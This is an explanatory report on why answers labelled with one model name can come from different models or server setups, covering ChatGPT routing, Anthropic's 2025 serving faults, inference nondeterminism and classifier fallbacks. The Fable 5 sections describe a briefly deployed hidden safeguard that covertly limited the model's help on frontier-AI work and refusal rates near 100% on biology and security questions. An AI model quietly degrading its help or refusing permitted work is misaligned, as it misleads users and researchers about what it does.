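GPT-5.1 made the arrangement harder to follow because its Instant model could itself decide to reason before answering. This did not replace the router, though Willison wrote in *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* that he had wondered whether it did. In Auto mode, the router first chose a model, and Instant, if chosen, could then decide whether to reason.

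When the model itself decides whether to reason, the decision depends on its weights, so the same snapshot keeps the same tendency to reason as long as its settings and prompts do not change. OpenAI can retrain a separate router without releasing a new model, which makes changes in behavior harder to attribute. OpenAI said in the system card that it planned to combine GPT-5's abilities in a single model, which would remove this source of change.

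As of the end of October 2026, a user's plan and menu choice largely determine which model answers in ChatGPT's main chat. Free and Go users get GPT-6 Luna. Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users get GPT-6 Sol and choose how much it reasons, from Instant up to Extra High if their plan includes it. The separate Pro option uses GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI announced the end of automatic switching only for Plus and Pro, so Business and Enterprise accounts may still have it.

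Even after a user chooses a model, ChatGPT can still switch to another for safety, and a user who reaches a usage limit may get a smaller one. OpenAI replaced the fallback for its default model in April 2026 and again in July, and neither replacement appeared in the menu. Since April, ChatGPT has also offered "Fast answers" to common factual questions when it has a high-confidence answer ready. These answers don't draw on the user's stored memories or earlier chats, and users can turn the feature off.

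### Emotional messages and GPT-4o

In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a second kind of routing, which could override a user's explicit model choice. On 28 September, Willison (2025) published a statement about it by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. When a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", the system might switch to a reasoning model or to a GPT-5 model designed to handle such subjects with extra care. Switching was temporary and happened message by message. ChatGPT would say which model was active if the user asked.

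Turley was responding to what he called strong reactions to GPT-4o's responses, so users had noticed a difference before he explained it. OpenAI had mentioned the plan earlier, but someone in the middle of a chat might not have known that the test had begun. A sudden change of tone could make a user suspect that another model had answered, but GPT-4o's own tone also varied. The model name shown at the Regenerate button was better evidence because it applied to a particular answer.

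Asking ChatGPT which model was answering was less useful than Turley's statement suggests, because the system chose a model separately for each message. For example, a user who has selected GPT-4o might write, "I haven't slept since my father died," and the system might send this message to GPT-5. The reply feels unfamiliar, so the user asks, "Which model are you?" The system may send this ordinary factual question back to GPT-4o. The answer "GPT-4o" would then be correct, even though GPT-5 wrote the reply that prompted the question.

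To name the earlier model correctly, the model now answering would need access to a record of which model wrote each message. OpenAI could supply this record along with the conversation. A researcher could test whether it does by sending emotional and neutral messages in random order, asking after each reply which model wrote it, and comparing the answers with the labels at the Regenerate button. The test would still compare two sources that OpenAI controls.

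On 3 October OpenAI changed which model received sensitive messages. It had updated GPT-5 Instant with guidance from mental health experts and said the model now handled signs of distress as well as GPT-5 Thinking did. Sensitive messages would go to GPT-5 Instant, which was faster, if the user had selected Auto or a non-reasoning model such as GPT-4o.

| Model answering a user who had selected GPT-4o | Ordinary message | Message flagged as sensitive |
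|---|---|---|
| Before the test | GPT-4o | GPT-4o |
| During the test in late September | GPT-4o | A reasoning model or GPT-5 |
| As the update of 3 October reached users | GPT-4o | Updated GPT-5 Instant |

A psychologist who studied how "GPT-4o" responded to grief in August, late September and mid-October could therefore have compared three models. Even in late September, some accounts may not have been in the test. Asking general questions would not have revealed the change, because the system rerouted only messages it classified as sensitive. The psychologist could have checked the result by sending the same messages to a dated GPT-4o snapshot through the API, since Turley described the routing as a feature of ChatGPT.

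OpenAI had good reason to use another model for these conversations, because GPT-4o was sycophantic and some ChatGPT users had experienced mental health crises. If a newer model responds better to someone in danger, the switch could prevent harm.

The objection is that an adult who had deliberately chosen GPT-4o got a different model at a vulnerable moment, possibly for no good reason. Suppose one message in 100 comes from someone in acute distress, and the system flags 90% of those messages and 5% of all others. Out of 10,000 messages, it would flag 90 from people in acute distress and 495 from everyone else, so about 85% of the switches would affect people who were not in acute distress. Some of those switches would have been intentional, because OpenAI's category was broader than acute distress. But a user who had written about an ordinary sad day could reasonably feel misjudged.

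OpenAI kept this routing when it ended the other kind for Plus and Pro in September 2026. AI companies have also begun sending some flagged coding and research requests to older models.

### A lower score from the same models

Suppose ChatGPT's fast model scores 0.60 on a test of agreeableness that runs from 0 to 1, and its reasoning model scores 0.30. If the router sends 10% of the questions to the reasoning model, the product's score is

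0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.57.

If the router later sends 40% of the questions there, the score becomes

0.6 × 0.60 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.48.

ChatGPT as a product would be less agreeable, although neither model had changed.

Suppose OpenAI also updates the fast model in the same month, and the new version scores 0.50. The product's score is then 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.42, which is 0.15 lower than at the start. How much of this drop is attributed to the router depends on which change one counts first.

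The share of the drop attributed to the router depends on which change comes first. If the router changes first, it lowers the score by 0.09, as before, and the update lowers it by another 0.06. If the update comes first, it affects 90% of the questions and lowers the score by 0.09. The router then moves 30% of the questions between two models whose scores differ by only 0.20, which lowers the score by another 0.06.

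One solution is to average the two. Let *s* be the share of questions that go to the reasoning model, *a* the fast model's score and *b* the reasoning model's score. Then

Δ*V* = Δ*s* (*b̄* − *ā*) + [(1 − *s̄*) Δ*a* + *s̄* Δ*b*],

where Δ means the change between the two dates and a bar means the average of the two dates. The first term is the part due to shares, and the bracket is the part due to models. In the example, each comes to −0.075.

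An outsider could work this out for ChatGPT as it was in autumn 2025. The Fast and Thinking modes provide *a* and *b*, and the labels on answers in Auto mode provide *s*. They would have to measure all three on both dates, because nobody can query last month's router.

The manual modes may also differ from what the router uses. For example, OpenAI's June 2026 help page gave a maximum conversation length for Thinking that applied only when the user selected it manually. The part due to models includes changes in settings. On 17 September 2025, OpenAI gave Plus users a shorter default thinking time for GPT-5 Thinking, which could change *b* without any change to the weights.

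Automatic switching ended for free users in December 2025, on the day that GPT-5.2 Instant became their default. A score that moved that week could therefore reflect the new model, the end of routing or both. The 7% figure helps to limit how much the end of routing could explain. If 7% of messages had gone to a reasoning model and the two models' scores differed by 0.30, as in the example, ending all reasoning would have raised the average score by only 0.07 × 0.30 = 0.021. A much larger change would have had to come mostly from the new model. But the end of routing could have mattered much more for a single topic that the router often sent to the reasoning model.

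The update of GPT-5.2 Instant on 10 February 2026 is a simpler case, because OpenAI announced a new version of one model and didn't mention any change to the router. The Decoder (2026) explained that this model answered people who selected it, people whose messages the router classified as not needing reasoning, and people who had used up their allowance for stronger models. Altman called the update "not a huge change". If the update had changed the model's score by 0.05, the average for a group that got 80% of its answers from the model would have changed by 0.04.

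### When the topic decides the model

These calculations use one share for all questions, but routers are designed to treat questions differently. "What temperature should I roast potatoes at?" and "Is it ever right to break a promise to a dying friend?" differ in difficulty and emotional content, and OpenAI's routers have used both to route questions.

Suppose 95% of people's messages are everyday questions, and the router sends 5% of these to the reasoning model. The other 5% of messages are about values, and the router sends 60% of them to the reasoning model. With the same two models as before, a survey that asked only about values would give ChatGPT an agreeableness score of 0.4 × 0.60 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.42. Over all messages, the score would be about 0.58, because the fast model answers 92% of them.

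The survey result fairly describes the answers people get when they ask about values in questions like the survey's, but it is a poor guide to the model most people use most of the time. To find out whether ChatGPT flatters people about their essays or business plans, a researcher should ask it about essays and business plans.

The opposite error is also possible. Questionnaire items are often a single sentence with four possible answers, which a router might classify as easy and send to the fast model. A person worried about an abortion or a family quarrel may write several paragraphs, which may go to a reasoning model or trigger the safety routing. The questionnaire results would then describe a model that such a person rarely gets.

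Comparing saved chats from the two models can also mislead, because the models may have received different kinds of messages. Suppose both models recommend professional help in 60% of conversations about distress and in 5% of all others. If half of the reasoning model's conversations are about distress, it will recommend help in 32.5% of its chats. If 1% of the fast model's conversations are about distress, its figure will be about 5.6%. The reasoning model will look far more cautious, although the two behave identically. Sending the same messages to both models would avoid this mistake.

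Doing this on a large scale is harder in ChatGPT than through the API, because OpenAI's terms forbid automatically extracting data from the app. A researcher who pastes in questions by hand may also reach a usage limit. In June 2026, a Plus subscriber could send up to 160 messages to GPT-5.5 every three hours before a mini model took over. A researcher who sent 200 survey questions as separate messages within that time would get the last 40 answers from the mini model. If those 40 questions were the ones about immigration, the researcher would report the mini model's answers on immigration as ChatGPT's.

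## Claude in August and September 2025: one model, different servers

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude began to complain that its answers had got worse, and some concluded that the company had weakened it on purpose. Anthropic denied this. In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published on 17 September, the company blamed three faults in the servers that run the model.

The suspicion was reasonable at the time. In I Like Kill Nerds' *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025), a developer complained that Opus 4.1, then the flagship Claude model, had lost track of a 7,000-word document after 2,000 words. Anthropic had tightened Claude Code's usage limits on 28 August, and the developer thought the company had either botched that change or degraded the model to cope with demand.

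Some of the complaints were justified this time. In a notice of 29 August, copied in IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic admitted that Opus 4.1 had given worse answers to some requests for 56.5 hours after an update to its serving software. Willison pointed out in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that complaints like this often turn out to be unfounded, and that Anthropic had said it did not change a model's weights without changing the version number.

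### Three faults in one month

Anthropic runs Claude on Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Customers reach it through Anthropic's apps and API, Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Vertex AI. Each kind of chip needs its own version of the serving software, so a single snapshot of the model runs on several versions that are supposed to give equally good answers.

| Fault | Claude models | Dates | Platforms |
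|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August; fix deployed from 4 September | Anthropic's own, Bedrock and, very rarely, Vertex AI |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 | 25–28 August | Anthropic's API (TPUs) |
| Corrupted output | Sonnet 4 | 25 August–2 September | Anthropic's API (TPUs) |
| Most likely token dropped | Haiku 3.5; possibly Opus 3 and some Sonnet 4 requests | From 25 or 26 August; rolled back on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 | Anthropic's API (TPUs) |

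In August 2025, Anthropic was preparing servers for a longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of up to a million tokens. On 5 August, some short requests to Sonnet 4 began going to these servers by mistake, at first about 0.8% of the total. On 29 August, Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread requests over its servers, which accidentally misrouted many more short requests. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Anthropic did not explain why these servers answered short requests badly, or how much worse the answers were.

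About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. The share of messages misrouted could have been much lower. For example, if each message had an independent 1% chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 36 messages would have a 1 − 0.99³⁶ ≈ 30% chance of having at least one misrouted.

The chances of each request being misrouted were not independent, because Anthropic's routing was "sticky". After one request had gone to a wrong server, the follow-ups would probably go there too. One user could therefore get a whole conversation of poor answers while a colleague had no trouble. The misrouted share also varied by platform, peaking at 0.18% on Bedrock and staying below 0.0004%, or one request in 250,000, on Vertex AI.

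Sticky routing can also mislead a researcher. Suppose 16% of conversations go to the wrong server, which lowers a value score by 20 points. If the researcher asks each question in a new conversation, they would measure a drop of about 3 points. If they ask all the questions in one conversation, the drop will probably be either zero or close to 20, and repeating the questions in that conversation won't reveal the server's effect.

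The corrupted output came from a configuration error on the TPU servers. An optimisation meant to speed up the software occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never have appeared. An English answer might contain a Thai greeting, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error.

The fault that dropped the most likely token had a longer history. To choose a token, Claude's software keeps only the most likely candidates, enough for their probabilities to add up to a threshold such as 0.99, and draws one at random. This requires ranking the candidates, which is slow because the calculation is spread over tens of chips or more. Anthropic used a faster method called approximate top-k, which can make mistakes about the least likely candidates but should always keep the most likely one.

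In December 2024 Anthropic noticed that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most likely token when the temperature was zero. The model calculated probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to 32 bits for speed. Because of this mismatch, two steps could rank different tokens highest, and the software then dropped the most likely one. Anthropic added a workaround.

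On 26 August 2025, Anthropic deployed new code that fixed the precision mismatch and removed the workaround, which it considered unnecessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug that sometimes made approximate top-k return completely wrong results, depending on the model's configuration and the batch size (the number of requests a server processes together).

This fault could distort a value score. Suppose a model answers a political statement with "agree" 90% of the time, "disagree" 8% of the time and something else 2% of the time. If the software drops "agree", the probability of "disagree" rises to 0.08 ÷ 0.10, or 80%. The model would then usually express the opposite opinion, although its weights had not changed. If this happened on 5% of requests, its rate of agreement would fall from 90% to 85.5%. Anthropic did not publish how often the real fault occurred.

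The company switched to an exact ranking method, which it found was no longer much slower. It warned that the switch could slightly change which tokens were included near the threshold, and that in rare cases users might want to adjust `top_p`. So the fix also slightly changed how the affected models ran, though their names stayed the same.

### Why the diagnosis took weeks

In early August, Anthropic could not distinguish the new complaints from the ones it always receives. It began investigating only late in the month, when the new complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Its benchmarks had not shown the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

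The company also admitted that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations. Suppose a model passes 80% of a 500-question test. Chance typically moves that result by about 1.8 percentage points. If 0.8% of requests go to a wrong server and all of them fail, the expected score falls by only 0.64 points, which a single run of the test would almost certainly miss.

Anthropic withdrew the faulty software from Opus 4.1 on 28 August, but the next day its load-balancing change sent far more Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. Because the faults overlapped, anyone who read all the complaints together would have seen no improvement. Anthropic noticed the jump in complaints on 29 August but did not immediately link it to the load-balancing change, which it considered routine.

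The token-selection bug was hard to reproduce even for people who had the code. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the result could depend on whether debugging tools were running. Anthropic could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there as a precaution.

Anthropic's privacy rules also slowed the investigation. They limit when its engineers can read users' conversations, especially ones that users have not sent in as feedback, so the engineers could not see many of the conversations in which Claude had failed. Anthropic has since promised to run quality tests continuously on the servers that customers use. These tests could catch a routing error that a test on a separate, correctly configured server would miss.

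### How much depends on Anthropic's word

Nearly all the evidence for this explanation comes from Anthropic. Users could see a Thai word in an English answer, but only the company could count the misrouted requests or find the configuration error. The compiler bug is the best supported of the three, because Anthropic published a small program that showed the precision mismatch and sent the compiler's engineers another that reproduced the top-k error. However, the company's statement is the only evidence that these errors affected Haiku 3.5 in August.

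Anthropic's successive accounts also differ on dates. In a status notice of 9 September (*Model output quality*, 2025), Anthropic described two bugs and gave 4 September as the end of the one that had affected Sonnet 4 since 5 August. According to the post-mortem, Anthropic only began deploying the fix on 4 September and did not finish doing so on its own platform until 16 September. A researcher who resumed a study of Sonnet 4 on 5 September because of the notice could still have reached a wrong server. The end date for Opus 4 is also uncertain, because the post-mortem gives 28 August but Anthropic was still rolling back the faulty software on 29 August.

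These differences look like corrections Anthropic made while it was still investigating, and they don't suggest a hidden model swap. Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. Outsiders can't verify that from the model's answers, though the company published much of what the developer at I Like Kill Nerds had demanded, including routing percentages and rollout dates. It identified no fault in Opus 4.1 after 28 August, so some complaints about that model remain unexplained.

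Outsiders could have tested part of the account while the faults lasted. The two faults confined to Anthropic's own API did not affect Bedrock or Vertex AI, which were supposed to run identical snapshots. On 27 August, for example, a researcher could have sent 1,000 identical prompts to one snapshot through both Anthropic's API and Vertex AI. If only the answers from Anthropic's API had contained stray Thai or Chinese characters, the serving software would have been a much more likely cause than the weights.

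### Identical weights at temperature zero

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explained why answers can vary even when every server works as intended and the temperature is zero.

Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. For example, if a computer that keeps three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and rounds this to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

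The main cause was batching, in which a server processes requests from several users at once. The software divides up the sums differently for small and large batches to keep the chip busy, so the rounding of one user's answer depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment. A common explanation was instead that the many parts of a GPU finish their work in an unpredictable order. The AI lab disagreed, because a GPU that repeated the same large multiplication 1,000 times got exactly the same result every time.

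To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a large open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The lab then rewrote the operations that add up numbers so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers came out the same.

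Both birthplaces are correct, so counting different texts exaggerates how much the content varied. In a political questionnaire, however, a model might give "agree" a probability of 50.01% and "disagree" 49.99%. At temperature 0, a tiny numerical change could then reverse the recorded answer. On the 62-item Political Compass Test, one such reversal would change the share of statements the model agrees with by 1.6 percentage points. At temperature 1, the model would agree about half the time either way, so an average over many runs would hardly change.

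The effect persists at higher temperatures. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured token probabilities on several GPUs and found that numerical variation was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8. It concluded that differences between models' benchmark scores were more likely to come from the models or the length of their answers than from this variation.

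Changing the serving software can have a much larger effect. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) cites a study in which benchmark scores shifted by up to 16.6 points when only this software changed. One mechanism is prefix caching, in which a server saves its calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reuses them. *Same Request, Different Answer* found that cached and uncached processing could give different answers even when a request ran alone, so batching is not the only cause. If a researcher sends the same long instructions before every question, the server may use cached calculations from the second question onward.

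### Making answers repeatable, and the cost

The lab's method makes a server slower to answer. In a speed test on a smaller Qwen model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the normal software, 55 seconds with the first repeatable version and 42 seconds after an improvement. Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) introduced a similar mode in SGLang, a widely available program for serving models. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the slowdown at about 34% for SGLang and 61.5% for the lab's version. The latter figure matches the increase from 26 to 42 seconds.

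Making one user's answers repeatable can also slow down other users' requests. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request that needed a repeatable answer forced its whole batch through the slower code and cut the server's output by 56%. It suggests this may be why operators mostly use such modes for debugging. Its solution is to generate text at normal speed and then, only for requests that need repeatable answers, check the text and redo the parts that fail. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads batches to controlled sizes so that the existing fast code performs its sums in the same order. It reports 15% to 324% more output than the lab's approach.

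These methods help people who run a model themselves, but customers of a commercial API depend on the provider to adopt one. Repeatability would also not have prevented the faults of August 2025, because a server can produce the same wrong output every time.

### Claude Code in 2026

Anthropic traced the Claude Code complaints of spring 2026 to causes further from the model's weights than those of the 2025 problems: a lower default reasoning effort, a bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning, and a system prompt instruction. The first two affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and the instruction also affected Opus 4.7.

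The bug came from a change meant to save money. When a user returned to a conversation after more than an hour, the server no longer had its saved calculations and had to process the whole conversation again. Anthropic decided to shorten that work by deleting Claude's old reasoning once, but the bug caused repeated deletions. Claude could still see what it had done but not why, so it repeated itself and made odd choices. The deletions also prevented the server from reusing its saved calculations, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast.

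The prompt instruction limited Claude to 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, 100 words in a final answer. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks without finding a problem and released it with Opus 4.7 on 16 April. Anyone who evaluated Opus 4.7 in Claude Code during its first four days therefore tested the new model with this instruction, which made it worse at coding.

Outsiders had found signs of a decline before Anthropic explained it. Techzine's *Debate over Claude's performance heats up among Developers* reported that Stella Laurenzo of the chipmaker AMD had concluded from an analysis of thousands of sessions that Claude had reasoned less deeply since the start of the year. The researcher Paul Calcraft doubted a separate claim that benchmark scores had dropped, because the scores came from different sets of tasks. He saw only limited differences where the tasks overlapped.

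Laurenzo dates the start of the decline to before the first of the three changes, which came in March. If it began in January or February, the changes can't explain all of it. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February, so a comparison with January might also have compared two different models. Running old and new snapshots through the API with the same effort setting could have distinguished between these explanations.

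Mint's *Did Anthropic ‘dumb down’ Claude Code?* quotes a statement from an Anthropic-affiliated account that the models themselves "didn't regress". Users still got worse results from the same models. Reproducing a model's behaviour requires a fixed snapshot, because different weights can give different answers in any setting, but a snapshot alone is not enough. To reproduce what a misrouted Sonnet 4 user saw on 31 August 2025, a researcher would need both the Sonnet 4 weights and the server that wrongly received the request, configured as it was that day, and Anthropic has published neither.

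## Flagged requests answered by an older model: GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Fable 5

In August 2025 some requests to Claude reached the wrong servers by accident. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began deliberately sending certain coding and research requests to an older model, much as OpenAI had already done with emotional conversations in ChatGPT. Both companies thought their new models might help someone carry out a serious cyberattack, and Anthropic also worried about biological weapons. They screened requests to the new models with classifiers, smaller automated systems that sort requests by topic and risk. When a classifier flagged a request, a weaker model could answer it.

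### GPT-5.3-Codex and a line in a log

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says the company had no definitive proof that the model was highly capable at cyberattacks, but couldn't rule it out and would take precautions, including routing "some high-risk traffic" to a less capable model. OpenAI's developer page *Cyber Safety* identifies that model as GPT-5.2.

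OpenAI had disclosed the practice, but at first its Codex programming tools did not tell users when it happened. On 12 February a subscriber described a case in *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the Hacker News forum. They had been using Codex since the morning, and in the afternoon it suddenly became much slower and felt different. They turned on detailed logging and found `gpt-5.2-2025-12-11` in the `model` field of a response.

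Without the log, the complaint would have been weak evidence, because GPT-5.3-Codex could be slow too. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user said it was about three times slower than its predecessor and wondered whether the servers were overloaded. The log showed which snapshot produced one response at 20:41 UTC, but not when the switch happened, because the subscriber had turned on logging only after noticing a difference.

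The log also didn't record why GPT-5.2 had answered. A participant in the forum thread suspected that OpenAI was running A/B tests on Codex users, which could have produced the same `model` field. The cyber classifier is the more likely cause, because OpenAI's documentation describes this switch between the two models and confirms that the responding model appears in the logs.

OpenAI rerouted requests from some people who had done nothing risky. It acknowledged that its system might flag legitimate work, including work unrelated to security, and warned that developers and security professionals might notice the effects while it adjusted its classifiers.

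According to the system card, a fast classifier first decides whether a text concerns cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model then judges how risky it is. OpenAI tested the reasoning model on deliberately difficult examples labelled by experts. It caught 77.8% of the risky user prompts, but 62.9% of the prompts it flagged were false alarms. For text written by the model, it caught 88.8% of the risky cases, and about 76% of its flags were false alarms. These rates could be higher or lower in ordinary traffic, which contains a different mix of cases. OpenAI wrote that it had accepted more false alarms to catch as many dangerous interactions as possible, and that it expected the rerouting to affect a very small part of its traffic.

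At first OpenAI applied these checks largely to whole accounts, though it planned to move to checking individual requests in most cases. People who had lost access to GPT-5.3-Codex could regain it by verifying their identity, but a later commenter in the *Ask HN* thread complained that the rerouting had come back despite verification. For a researcher, a restriction on the account is worse than a switch for one request. Suppose a university group runs a security benchmark and then a questionnaire about political values from the same account. If the benchmark leads OpenAI to restrict the account, GPT-5.2 may answer the whole questionnaire, even though no classifier flagged any of its questions.

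OpenAI also added rerouting notices to a test version of its command-line tool and promised to add them to its other Codex products within days.

Fortune (2026) reported at launch that OpenAI was holding back full API access because of the cyber risk. According to a policy quoted in the forum thread, OpenAI would temporarily withdraw the model from an API customer whose traffic looked suspicious, and the customer's requests would then return an error with the code `cyber_policy`. A Codex subscriber under the same suspicion would instead get answers from another model. The error is safer for research, as it is with retired model names, because researchers can't mistake it for an answer from the model they requested.

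Researchers can no longer repeat the episode in its original setting because, according to the title of another forum thread, *GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex have been sunset in Codex with ChatGPT subscriptions*.

### Two safeguards that people confuse

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 together on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair, they have the same weights. Mythos 5 was available to a small number of vetted partners, while Fable 5 was available to everyone and had additional safeguards. Two names therefore referred to one snapshot, the reverse of the usual problem of one name referring to several. Measurements of Mythos 5's values should also hold for Fable 5 when the system prompt and settings are the same and no safeguard intervenes.

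Fable 5's new classifiers screened for four kinds of request: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation (extracting a model's outputs or reasoning to train another model) and frontier AI development (here, building the most advanced language models). At launch, Anthropic treated the last kind differently from the others.

| At launch | Cyber, biology and chemistry, distillation | Frontier AI development |
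|---|---|---|
| Who answered a flagged request in Anthropic's apps | Claude Opus 4.8, an older model | Fable 5, with its effectiveness deliberately limited |
| Did the user get a notice? | Yes | No |
| What an API customer received | A refusal, unless they had enabled a fallback | An answer with no sign of the intervention |

Anthropic has since removed its original description of the hidden safeguard from the system card, but others had already copied it. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) reproduced a long passage on 10 June. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, quoted the statements that the safeguards would "not be visible to the user" and that Fable 5 would "not fall back to a different model".

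Anthropic would instead use methods such as modifying the prompt or applying steering vectors, which are sets of numbers added to a model's internal calculations to shift its answers in a chosen direction. Neither method changes the weights or brings in another model. A log like the one from Codex would not have revealed the intervention, because its `model` field would correctly have shown Fable 5. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

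Many secondary accounts misdescribe the hidden safeguard. WinBuzzer called it a measure against distillation, but the original card lists distillation among the categories with a visible fallback. Tech Jacks Solutions claimed that Fable 5 silently fell back to Opus 4.8 before 11 June, but the hidden safeguard described in the card involved no fallback.

The hidden safeguard could have misled a study of values as well as a test of skill. A researcher who counted how often several models refused to help with work on frontier AI would have recorded Fable 5 as willing to help, because it answered flagged requests, even though Anthropic was limiting that help. A researcher who graded the quality of the answers might have concluded that the model lacked the ability.

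Anthropic reversed the policy within two days. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's statement to the magazine WIRED, in which it apologised and said that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". On 11 June, Anthropic announced on X that flagged requests about frontier AI development would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as flagged cyber and biology requests already did. API customers would get a reason for each refusal.

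Anthropic rewrote the card on the same day. According to its changelog, an earlier version described the initial safeguards, and their replacement triggers a fallback to an Opus model. Readers now need Willison's or thezvi's copy to see what Anthropic originally announced.

Anthropic suspended access to both models on 12 June after a US government export-control directive, as Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* notes. The hidden safeguard was therefore in public use for at most three days. Nobody outside Anthropic is known to have measured its effect, and no outsider can do so now. Fable 5 was available again by August, with the visible version of the safeguard.

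### Benchmark scores from more than one model

The visible fallbacks were far more common and caused testers more trouble. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, reports that in June Opus 4.8 automatically answered flagged prompts in Anthropic's apps, and that Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log event rather than in the answer. Testers who saved only the answers would have mixed two models' work with no way to separate it later.

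Most testers used the API, where a flagged prompt produced a refusal by default. They could count the refusal as a failure, or enable a fallback that sent the prompt to Opus 4.8. Let *r* be the share of questions that the classifiers flag, *a* Fable 5's accuracy on the other questions, and *b* Opus 4.8's accuracy on the flagged ones. The same test can then produce three scores:

- With fallback: (1 − *r*)*a* + *rb*
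- With refusals counted as failures: (1 − *r*)*a*
- On unflagged questions only: *a*

Vals AI, a company that tests models, published scores both with fallback and with refusals counted as failures. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, Fable 5 scored 93.18% with fallback and ranked second. When refusals were counted as failures, it scored 55.56% and ranked 94th.

If both figures come from the same run, they can be used to estimate how often Fable 5 refused. The difference between them, 37.62%, is *rb*, the share of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 got right. Since *b* can't exceed 100%, Fable 5 refused at least 37.6% of the questions. Since *a* can't exceed 100% either, it answered at least 55.56% of them, so *r* is at most 44.4%. Fable 5's accuracy on the questions it answered must then have been between 89% and 100%, so its score of 55.56% mostly reflects how often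 it refused.

An average over many subjects can hide this. Vals AI reported that the model refused almost 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, but counting refusals as failures lowered its score on Vals AI's overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%. Anyone who looked only at the index would have thought the safeguards hardly mattered, even though a biologist would have found the model nearly unusable.

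Other organisations made different choices:

| Test | Share flagged | Treatment | Result for "Fable 5" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis, Intelligence Index | About 8% | Included Opus 4.8's answers | 64.9, first place |
| Humanity's Last Exam, in the same index | 9% | Included Opus 4.8's answers | 53%, a record at the time |
| Agents' Last Exam | About 35% | Reported untouched tasks separately from the total | 22.8% on untouched tasks, 22.0% in total |
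| ARC Prize | Not measured | Declined to run its verified tests | None |

ARC Prize's reason was data retention, not the fallback. Anthropic required all users of Fable 5 to let it keep their prompts for 30 days, and ARC Prize did not want to hand over its private questions.

Agents' Last Exam consists of long tasks, and Claude Code sometimes switched models in the middle of one. Opus 4.8 then continued from Fable 5's unfinished work, so the result can't be attributed to either model alone. The pass rate on tasks that involved Opus 4.8 was 17.6%. The gap between this and 22.8% is more likely due to Opus 4.8, the weaker model, or to the switch itself than to harder tasks. The flagged tasks covered different subjects, but they were probably no harder for GPT-5.5, which passed 23.8% of the untouched tasks and 24.0% of the full set.

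The published figures for this test are also slightly inconsistent. If 35% of tasks had a pass rate of 17.6% and the rest 22.8%, the total would be 21.0%. The published total of 22.0% implies that Opus 4.8 took part in only about 15% of the tasks. The testers may have used different definitions of a refused task and a diverted one.

The newsletter's chart shows a fallback rate of 100% for ProgramBench, a programming test, so a score labelled "Fable 5" on that test would include work by Opus 4.8 on every task. Ordinary users met the fallback much less often. WinBuzzer reports that more than 95% of sessions had no fallback, so the rate on a specialised test is a poor estimate of the public's.

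On subjects the classifiers rarely flagged, testers could still measure Fable 5 directly by discarding the few answers that came from Opus 4.8. In biology and cybersecurity, this left almost nothing to score, so the newsletter was close to right about those subjects when it concluded that Anthropic's safeguards had made it impossible to measure Fable 5's capabilities directly.

### What "max with fallback" measures

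Artificial Analysis has used the label "Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)" for a later model. "Max" refers to the highest effort setting. If "with fallback" has the same meaning as in the company's test of Fable 5, the score includes answers from the models that took over flagged requests. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* and its counterpart for the Fable models, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, these depend on the subject:

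| Model selected | Cybersecurity | Biology and chemistry | Frontier AI development | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | An Opus model | An Opus model |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | Blocked |
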